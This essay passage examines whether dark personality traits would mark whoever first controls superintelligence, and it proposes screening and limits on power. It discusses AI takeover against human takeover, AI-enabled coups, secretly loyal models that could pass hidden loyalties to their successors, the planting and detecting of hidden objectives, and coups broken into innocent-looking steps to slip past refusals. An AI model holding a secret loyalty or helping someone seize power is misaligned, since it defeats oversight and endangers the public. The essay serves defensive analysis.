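If dark traits make rulers cling to power, those who give it up willingly should be milder people, and some cases fit. Juan Carlos I inherited most of Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and used them to help turn Spain into a democracy. Gorbachev introduced contested elections and resigned in 1991 without using the army to stay in power. Althaus and Baumann list both men among the autocrats who seemed more benevolent. They also list Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who stepped down as prime minister in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011.

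Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia was the only one of Nai and Toros's 14 autocrats whom experts did not place towards the dark end of the study's main dimension. In 2018 he resigned within days when crowds protested against his staying in power. The experts probably rated him after Armenia's 2017 election, in which case his resignation can't have influenced them, but his is only one case.

Other cases do not fit. The Roman dictator Sulla had many of his opponents killed and then gave up his office in about 80 BC. George Washington declined to seek a third term, yet experts rated him only slightly below the average president in narcissism. That rating would still put him about half a standard deviation above ordinary people. Nixon ranked second among the presidents for traits of narcissistic personality disorder, and resigned in 1974 because Congress was about to remove him.

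Giving up power is therefore good evidence of character only if the ruler could have kept it. Whether he could have is often hard to establish, even for Juan Carlos, who may have thought a Spanish king would last longer in a democracy than in another dictatorship.

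## What this implies for whoever first controls superintelligence

The first person to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, will probably be bolder and more narcissistic than average. If that person gets there through an ordinary career in business or politics, the evidence gives little reason to expect unusual callousness. Someone who seizes control illegally is more worrying, because callous people are probably overrepresented among the few who would try it. Nobody has ever held such power, so every claim about the person who will is extrapolated from people with much less.

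### Three routes to control

A person could gain control of superintelligence as head of the company that builds it, as head of a government that takes charge of it, or as a member of a small group that seizes it. Each route involves seeking, winning and keeping power.

| Step | Head of an AI company | Head of a government | Small group that seizes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Founds a company or competes to run one | Stands for office or rises through a ruling party | Decides to break the law |
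| Winning | Wins over investors and staff, then builds superintelligence before rivals do | Wins office, holds it when superintelligence arrives, and takes charge of the system | Gets access to a powerful enough system and overcomes resistance |
| Keeping | Holds off the board, employees and the state | Outlasts elections, courts and rivals | Holds off accomplices, the army and foreign states |

Researchers know most about the early steps of a business career. Narcissists want to lead and have a small advantage in being picked, while psychopathy makes almost no difference. In the survey of Hungarian workers, company founders scored higher on psychopathy than other people, but this is one result from a small sample and can't be used to judge any particular founder.

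No study covers the race between companies to build superintelligence. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to ignore warning signs and skip precautions when they develop advanced AI, which would make an accident more likely. Such recklessness usually damages a career, but it could help them win a race that happens only once. For example, if one of five equally capable companies skips its safety tests and so becomes twice as likely to win as each of the others, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 33%.

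The evidence linking dark-triad traits to winning office is mixed. As conscripts, future Finnish politicians rated themselves as more honest than other conscripts rated themselves, while experts rated American presidents well above ordinary people on the core features of psychopathy. If a head of government were the first to control superintelligence, that person would be whoever was in office when it arrived, which favours rulers who stay in power for a long time. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year, someone who rules for twenty years is five times as likely to be in power at the time as someone who rules for four. Traits that help a ruler stay in office therefore matter more in this case than traits that help a candidate win one election, and researchers have studied them much less.

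The evidence hardly covers seizures of power. The experts who rated autocrats mostly judged men who had first won elections, and the biographies of dictators cover a few notorious cases. The people with an opportunity to take control of superintelligence could also be an unusual mixture of generals, officials and engineers, or they could be thieves. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter worries about companies that keep a dangerous model unused but fail to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who stole them would have the skill and the inclination to break into a large company or a government.

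Some people could shape superintelligence without holding high office. Althaus and Baumann point out that in several proposals for making AI safe, developers train increasingly capable systems on the feedback of a particular person or group. A company might choose the people who give this feedback for their technical judgment or patience, so findings about chief executives and presidents would not apply to them.

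### The 2017 emails at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about one person's control of advanced AI before anyone could build it. In 2017 they were discussing how to turn their nonprofit laboratory into a company that could raise far more money, and Elon Musk wanted control of that company. That September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He objected that the proposed structure could give Musk sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever and Brockman thought his conduct in the negotiations showed how much control mattered to him.

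They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a rival laboratory, might create one. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

The email is good evidence that people close to the technology took the danger seriously, but poor evidence about anyone's personality. The founders were bargaining, and a person may want control for fear of what others would do with it. Sutskever and Brockman thought it unwise to build a structure that would let anyone become a dictator if he chose to, an objection that did not depend on Musk having a bad character.

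In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI or merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board that year. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

The emails became public through a lawsuit Musk brought in 2024, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). At the trial, both sides brought up the early disputes over control (International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026)).

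On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The litigation has therefore not settled who should control superintelligence.

### What a seizure of power would reveal

Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that anyone who took over the world with AI would probably be worse than the average person. He writes that people differ enormously in how moral they are, and that the one who seizes power may well be a "self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and presents the piece as a rough note.

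If callous people are much more willing than others to seize power, they will make up a larger share of the people willing to seize it than of the people with the opportunity. Suppose 1,000 people have the opportunity and 20 of them are highly callous. If a fifth of the callous people and 1% of the rest would take it, about 14 people would be willing, and four of them would be callous. Callous people would then be 29% of the willing group, compared with 2% of everyone who had the opportunity. If only 5% of the callous people were willing, their share would be about 9%.

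Nobody has measured how willing either group would be to seize power. Surveys link dark traits to support for political violence, which makes a difference in willingness plausible, but supporting violence in a questionnaire is far easier than planning a coup. In both versions of the example, most of the people willing to seize power are not highly callous. They might be idealists, or people who fear that a rival is about to act.

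Davidson uses this argument to compare a human takeover with one by AI itself. He thought the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than most people, because their developers had rewarded them for it, whereas evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness. But a fair comparison must be between a human who would seize power and an AI that would.

We know less about the values of future AI than about human values, so AI systems that seize power could have worse values than humans who do, even if AI values are better on average. Suppose human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale where higher is better, AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and any human or AI below −2 seizes power. The humans who seize power would then average −2.4, and the AI systems that do so would average −2.9.

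Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and respect the law. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but they might still have given it fairly good values. A human takeover would carry an additional danger, because people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

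The same correction applies to his argument about humans. If obedience to law matters more than goals, then seizing power is strong evidence that someone is willing to break rules but weaker evidence that they enjoy cruelty. Researchers measure these traits separately. The three-part model of psychopathy, for example, places rule-breaking mostly under disinhibition and cruelty mostly under meanness.

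### Replies to the comparison

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought Davidson's conclusion depended on how hard it is to give AI the values its developers intend. An AI that took over might still be fairly benevolent if this is easy, but its values could be almost anything if it is hard. One commenter expected the problem to get harder as developers relied more on rewarding AI for completing tasks and less on rewarding it for being pleasant. Davidson partly agrees and warns that such training could produce systems that care mainly about being productive.

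Another objection was that an AI takeover would be more likely to kill everyone than a human one. Few people want humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, whether it's love or submission. A critic replied that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them. Hitler had to keep enough Germans on his side to fight his wars. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

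The original commenter argued that even then, the survivors' descendants could eventually build something better, whereas extinction is permanent. Others added that a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. But superintelligence may give that ruler ways to prevent both.

These replies are more about whether AI or humans are the greater danger than about who would seize power. Hardly anyone in the discussion disputed that a human who seized power would probably be worse than average. Davidson's warning about such a person would stand even if he were wrong about AI.

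### Why the harm might not end

Althaus and Baumann are most concerned about a malevolent ruler whose power never ends. Past dictators died, and their successors could undo some of what they had done, as Stalin's did within weeks. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with AI that reliably obeyed him and a way to copy his mind onto a computer so he need not die. He might rule the Earth and eventually far more, and nobody would be left to restrain any sadism he had.

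They also describe harm that could come earlier. People with dark traits seem more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise, so a conflict between two such leaders could escalate more easily. AI systems might also learn these habits from the people who train them. A sadist with advanced technology could cause far more suffering than any earlier tyrant could.

The case for permanent harm depends on the ruler being almost impossible to remove. If a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it will last 50 years on average, about as long as a very long reign. If the chance is 0.01%, the average is 10,000 years. Better surveillance and obedient police could plausibly reduce the risk from revolts, and immortality would remove the risk of death from old age, but the regime would also have to avoid mistakes, foreign attack and a change of mind by the ruler. We can't estimate how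 likely that is from the psychology of dark traits.

Althaus and Baumann call their specific scenarios speculative and the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks fairly weak. But their argument does not depend on malevolent rulers being common, because even a 1% chance of such a ruler would be a serious risk if the harm could last for thousands of years.

They also suspect that the most dangerous people are the ones researchers have studied least. Someone who is callous but patient, sociable and self-controlled has little reason to see a therapist and may never commit a crime. Such a person would also be well placed on all three routes, because each requires years of planning or earning trust. The low average correlations between psychopathy and leadership are only slightly reassuring, since the averages include many impulsive people who ruin their own chances.

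### If allies become unnecessary

The following argument is an untested inference from existing evidence. Disagreeable people seem to gain nothing overall at work because they alienate potential allies. If AI made allies less necessary, aggression might become an advantage.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which machines built to obey the plotters would have done.

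In Anderson's data, disagreeableness had an effect on power of about +.11 through aggression and −.16 through lack of generosity. If generosity stopped mattering and nothing else changed, only the +.11 would remain. If one person in 1,000 won power, the winners would then average nearly 0.4 standard deviations above the population in disagreeableness. About 5% of them would be more than two standard deviations above the population average, compared with 2.3% of everyone. If generosity mattered half as much as it does now, the winners would average only about 0.1 standard deviations above the population.

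Even the larger shift is modest, and it probably overstates the change during most of a career. The head of an AI company still has to attract investors and researchers for years before AI can replace anyone, and a politician has to win votes. Alienating people would therefore hurt a contender's chances until the last step. If one in ten of the remaining contenders wins that step, and disagreeableness has a correlation of .11 with winning it, the step would raise the winner's expected disagreeableness by about 0.2 standard deviations.

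The inference could also fail because the benefits of aggression, like its costs, depend on how other people react. A manager who shouts gets his way because his colleagues are afraid of him. Shouting at software would be useless, so if AI did all the work, office bullying might lose its benefits as well as its costs.

But the last step could reward a willingness to use force. Suppose callousness correlates .4 with readiness to order an attack, and the tenth of contenders most ready to do so win. The winners would average 0.7 standard deviations above the contenders' mean in callousness. There is no evidence for a correlation as high as .4, but the .11 figure comes from graduates' careers in ordinary firms and could be far too low for a coup.

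Losing the need for allies may matter most after someone has won power. A dictator whose army cannot desert him would no longer have to keep generals and party bosses content. A kind ruler would also no longer have to reward brutal supporters, so the effect depends on the character of the person who gains control.

### Whether secure power improves people

The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives a much more hopeful account of a ruler who needs nobody. Its author thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than other people, and that most rulers who did terrible things were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use and excellent advice. He would also have decades to reflect and become a better person. The author expects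 that this improvement would usually outweigh both the effects of selection and the damage done by competing for power.

The essay argues that one ruler would be less dangerous than many rivals, each with an AI that can invent new weapons. Its author still puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control, and would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people have better plans. Davidson makes a weaker version of the point about security. He thinks many bad people do harm because it gets them something, so they may behave better once they already have everything.

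A commenter on the essay compared this to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". He argued that a person who tortures others for profit is already evil, because a decent person would refuse the profit, and that removing the temptation would not make the torturer care about his victims. The author replied that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler, and that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, which would be enough for a good future on average.

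The evidence supports some of the essay's premises better than others. Most people do seem to have few psychopathic traits, as in Babiak's corporate sample. The findings on business careers fit the premise that powerful people are only somewhat worse than average, but that premise is less secure for presidents and untested for people who seize power.

The claim that rulers do harm out of fear or ignorance is partly right, as Iraq's coups and China's false harvest reports suggest. But better information helps only a ruler willing to hear it, and Mao dismissed the minister who criticised his policy. The author concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers and may tell even a superintelligence to flatter them.

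The essay's conclusion depends most on its least supported premise, that secure power makes people better. There is almost no evidence for this. In Bendahan's experiment, followers could not punish their leaders, who often broke their own standards. But the leaders had money to gain, so we can't tell how they would have behaved if they already had all they wanted. Cynics who seek power partly because they fear exploitation might relax once they felt safe, but nobody has followed such people for long enough to find out.

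### A controller with little empathy

The hopeful account needs the ruler to care about other people at least a little, because abundance makes generosity cheap. Suppose a ruler owns everything and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of his wealth, a common assumption in economics. If he gives everyone else's wealth a weight of *w* compared with his own, the share he will give away is

share = w / (1 + w)

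A fairly selfish ruler with a *w* of 0.01 would give away about 1%. If AI had made the world economy a thousand times larger, that 1% would be ten times what the whole world produces today. A ruler with a *w* of 0 would give away nothing, however rich he became. If *w* were negative, as it might be for a sadist, he would spend money to make people worse off, and abundance would make that cheap too.

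The difference between caring about others slightly and not at all would therefore matter more than a large difference among people who all care to some degree. Most research on leaders cannot detect this difference, because correlations show only whether powerful people are somewhat more callous on average. The outcome here would depend on whether one person cares about strangers at all. Even highly psychopathic people may care a little, and a questionnaire score cannot be converted into a value of *w*.

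People would want more than wealth from such a ruler. He could make everyone rich and still forbid them to leave, criticise him or choose their own government. Narcissism is particularly relevant because it has the best-supported link to seeking and winning power. Safety and riches might satisfy a frightened or greedy ruler, but a narcissistic one would still need admiration, and he might keep people alive and comfortable but expect them to worship him in return.

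A callous ruler with no such need might find AI companions more amusing than human subjects, as one person in the discussion of Davidson's argument predicted. He would then have no use for people and no wish to harm them. Their welfare would depend on whether he wanted the land and energy they used.

Time to reflect would not necessarily help. Reflection can make someone's values more consistent, but a person who starts with no concern for others could think for centuries without finding a reason to develop any. The essay's author accepts that some people would never improve, and that rule by one of them would be a catastrophe.

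How often this would happen depends on how the ruler gains control. The author's estimate of 1% to 10% applies to the people who now seem most likely to gain control, and the evidence on ordinary careers gives no strong reason to put it much higher. In the earlier example, where callous people were twenty times as willing as others to seize power, someone who seized it had a 29% chance of being highly callous. Not every callous ruler would produce a horrible outcome, but an argument that relies on most people's goodwill is weakest when the ruler took power in a way most people would refuse to.

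## Screening leaders and limiting what any one of them controls

No existing test can reliably keep callous or manipulative people out of powerful posts, and rulers could use an official test against their rivals. Limits on what one person can do with AI are more promising because they don't require anyone to judge the leader's character. By late 2026, though, the American government and the main AI companies had agreed mostly on voluntary safety checks, which do little to restrain a chief executive or a president.

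### Tests that people cannot fake

Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, by which they mean strongly elevated dark traits, including sadism. They compare using these measures to vetting people for security clearances. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators question an applicant's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. Most people would find this intolerable for a routine job but accept it when the stakes are high.

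All the screening methods considered here have serious weaknesses. Reports from former colleagues are harder to manipulate than questionnaire answers, but a candidate may have charmed or bribed the colleagues. Brain scans might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of pain. However, researchers would have to develop such a scan on known cases, who are mostly people whose behaviour got them into trouble. A scan based on impulsive offenders could miss someone patient and self-controlled. Other tests set people a task without telling them which trait it measures, but the few that exist seem to have low validity.

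Althaus and Baumann also argue that a trusted test could help even when people already suspect a leader. Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but without objective evidence, their supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander, and making it was dangerous. If everyone had seen and trusted the same test result, opponents could have acted together. The public would have to accept the result, though, and voters in polarised countries already disagree about evidence much simpler than a brain scan.

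### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people are candidates for senior posts and 7% of them score above the cut-off for a dark trait. That matches the earlier estimate of the share of very narcissistic people among winners of a one-in-1,000 contest. Suppose also that a test correctly flags 80% of the people above the cut-off and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
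|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Below the cut-off | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| All candidates | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 149 people flagged, about 38%, are true cases. If 1% of candidates were above the cut-off, as might be true of psychopathy, that share would fall to about 7%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Of those who pass, 1.6% are above the cut-off, compared with 7% of the original group. A board with plenty of good candidates might think this worth losing the 93 who were wrongly flagged. But publishing the results would brand those 93 people as dangerous. If everyone flagged took a second test with the same error rates, about 83% of those flagged again would be true cases, but the two tests together would miss 25 of the 70 instead of 14. The second test would also help much less if it relied on the same colleagues,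 who would probably repeat their mistakes.

Real tests are probably much less accurate than this. If scores follow a bell curve, the error rates in the example require a correlation of more than .8 between the test and the trait. Acquaintances' ratings, for example, correlate only about .45 with people's ratings of themselves. A test that correlated .45 with the trait and flagged the same number of people would catch about 30 of the 70, and four in five of the people it flagged would not have the trait.

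Faking makes the remaining errors more dangerous. Suppose ten of the 70 are practised liars, and the test catches 20% of them and 90% of the other 60. It still catches 56 people, so its overall accuracy looks the same. But eight of the 14 people it misses are practised liars, who made up only one in seven of the original group. Researchers who checked the test on ordinary volunteers would not notice this.

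### The law and the examiner

American law restricts some of these methods. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center, a furniture-rental chain, had broken disability law by making employees who wanted promotion take a clinical personality test. A 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants, but it exempts the government. Screening candidates for elected office is even harder. The US Constitution sets the qualifications for president, so Congress probably could not require presidential candidates to pass a test without an amendment.

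Candidates could volunteer for the test instead. Althaus and Baumann point out that people who seek high office have a reason to give credible evidence that they can be trusted. If most candidates took the test, refusing would look suspicious. But with the error rates in the example, an honest candidate has a one in ten chance of failing, which is a good reason to refuse.

Screening also gives power to whoever runs it. Soviet psychiatrists confined dissidents in hospitals after diagnosing them with "sluggish schizophrenia", and Althaus and Baumann fear that governments might likewise brand opponents as psychopaths. An examiner could even fail an innocent rival without falsifying results, by repeating the test. If a test wrongly flags 10% of people and its errors are independent, an innocent person who takes it seven times has a 52% chance (1 − .9⁷) of failing at least once. Fixing the rules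 on retesting and having several parties jointly appoint the examiners would make this harder, though a ruler who already controls the courts could ignore both safeguards.

Screening is best suited to appointed posts, such as generals, senior security staff and chief executives whom a board hires from outside. Many of the people who might control superintelligence, such as company founders and thieves who steal an AI model, would never be screened because nobody appoints them. Althaus and Baumann think screening would be useful even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it.

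### Other ways of choosing leaders

Organisations can change how they choose leaders without diagnosing anyone, for example by appointing people whom the selectors have known for longer. In Grijalva's data, narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders was half as large among people who had known each other for more than a week as among newer acquaintances. With one post per 1,000 people, halving the advantage would reduce the winners' average narcissism from 0.61 to 0.30 standard deviations above the population average. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and long service also gives a skilled office politician more time to win over the director who decides.

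Subordinates see conduct that superiors miss, but they rated narcissistic leaders as slightly more effective than others, so a general question about effectiveness would not keep narcissists out. Questions about particular acts, such as taking credit for other people's work or punishing someone who brought bad news, should be harder to answer from a general impression. The company should also pick the raters, so that a bully cannot leave out his victims. Former subordinates can answer most safely because the candidate can no longer punish them, though some may want revenge.

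If leaders were drawn at random from the whole population, ruthless people would have no advantage, and dark traits would be as common among leaders as in the population. Althaus and Baumann note that this may be better than fierce competition, but that a good selection procedure could do better than a lottery. A lottery among qualified candidates removes less of the advantage, because the candidates have already competed to qualify. In the earlier example of three contests, which left the winners 0.82 standard deviations more narcissistic than average, replacing the last contest with a lottery would leave them about 0.55 above average. It would also stop selecting for whatever skill the last contest rewarded. In the Zurich experiment, lotteries hardly changed how many leaders behaved selfishly.

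Wider political changes could also affect who rises. Althaus and Baumann suggest reducing polarisation and political instability, and promoting more women, because men score higher on dark traits. If men average half a standard deviation higher than women on psychopathy, raising women's share of senior posts from 20% to 50% would lower the average psychopathy score in those posts by about 0.15 standard deviations. This assumes that the gap between men and women is as large among those who rise as in the general population.

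### Limits that apply to any leader

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends limits that do not depend on who is in charge. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, get around a company's security or give a model a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would seem to serve the public but act for one person when it mattered. If it helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

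Refusal has limits because a coup can consist largely of steps that look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and finding a weakness in a computer network is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Any single conversation may therefore give a model no reason to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want companies to keep logs and review them for patterns across many sessions, and to have several independent groups try to trick the models into helping. These measures would not be enough for weapons, since a single wrong response could be disastrous.

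To find secret loyalties in an AI model, auditors would need to examine its training data and inner workings. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to the training data discovered a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not. This is encouraging, but a chief executive with thousands of AI systems could hide a loyalty much better than the researchers hid that objective. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want to make secret loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Staff would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal any later tampering.

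The greatest threat, in their view, comes from senior executives, who can demand access that no ordinary employee would get. Companies should therefore require several people's permission before anyone uses an AI model without its safeguards. Suppose 2% of officials would go along with a seizure of power and three of them must approve each request. If the three were chosen at random, all of them would be willing only eight times in a million. But a leader who can choose the three will look for willing people, so someone else has to appoint them.

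The same principle applies to armies. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy such systems from several developers, so that a secret loyalty built in by one developer could not spread through the whole force. They also want companies to share powerful capabilities with auditors, legislators and other outsiders. They accept that giving more people access to an AI that can design weapons creates more chances for misuse, and that a single national AI project could reduce dangerous racing between companies, even though it would make a coup easier.

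### Whether a board can remove the chief executive

A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may count for little in practice. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A leader's dependence on his staff won't always restrain him, since OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat the board meant to oversee him.

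At SpaceX, which also develops AI, the board no longer has even the legal power to remove the chief executive. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only holders of a special class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owns about 94% of that class, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Shareholders who want to sue must together hold at least 3% of the stock, which would be worth about $45 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. In 2025, Musk said he wanted enough control of Tesla to set its direction, but not so much that he couldn't be thrown out "if I go crazy".

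Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between two groups. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, their share follows the public shareholders' votes. At least four founders must therefore act together to outvote the public shareholders.

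The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace the directors it elects with people willing to dismiss him. That is slower than a direct vote, and a chief executive could use the time to rally staff and investors, as happened at OpenAI. The founders are also a close group who left OpenAI together, and two of them, Amodei and the company's president, are brother and sister. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the president also sits on the board's nominating committee, which stock-exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Spreading power among seven people is still safer than giving it all to one, but less so if they tend to agree.

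### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the monitoring as well, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

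The accord is not a law, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and sets no testing method. It mainly addresses models that misbehave, not executives who misuse them. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". That test could miss a model that a chief executive secretly intended to obey him above everyone else, because the model would be operating as he intended. The same auditors and board committees could look for hidden loyalties, but the accord does not require them to.

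Other steps were just as tentative. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, and in October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Altman wrote in June that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI could abandon that aim without breaking any rule.

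### Judging character or limiting power

Even a perfect test for callousness would leave much of the danger. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who had a chance to seize power, about 14 were willing to, and only four of those were highly callous. Screening would remove those four but leave about ten others, including idealists and frightened rivals. A test taken before appointment also cannot detect changes that power later causes. Limits on what any one leader controls apply to all these people, including those who were harmless when they took office.

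But a leader can try to remove these limits, whereas he can't undo a screening test he has already failed. Davidson and colleagues expect some limits to last longer than others. A company can quickly rewrite its internal policy, while a law is hard to pass but also hard to repeal. If a limit is written into a contract between a government and an AI company, the government can't change it alone. Limits that hardly slow researchers down are also easier to defend, because a leader has no good excuse for abolishing them. Some leaders might plan a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable limits could stop them.

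Using both screening and limits on power would help. If screening cut the share of dangerous leaders from 7% to 1.6%, and limits stopped four in five of those who remained, about 0.3% of leaders would be dangerous and not stopped by either safeguard. The real share could be higher, because the calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. The dangerous leaders most likely to pass screening are skilled manipulators, who may also be the best at persuading a board that a limit is no longer needed.
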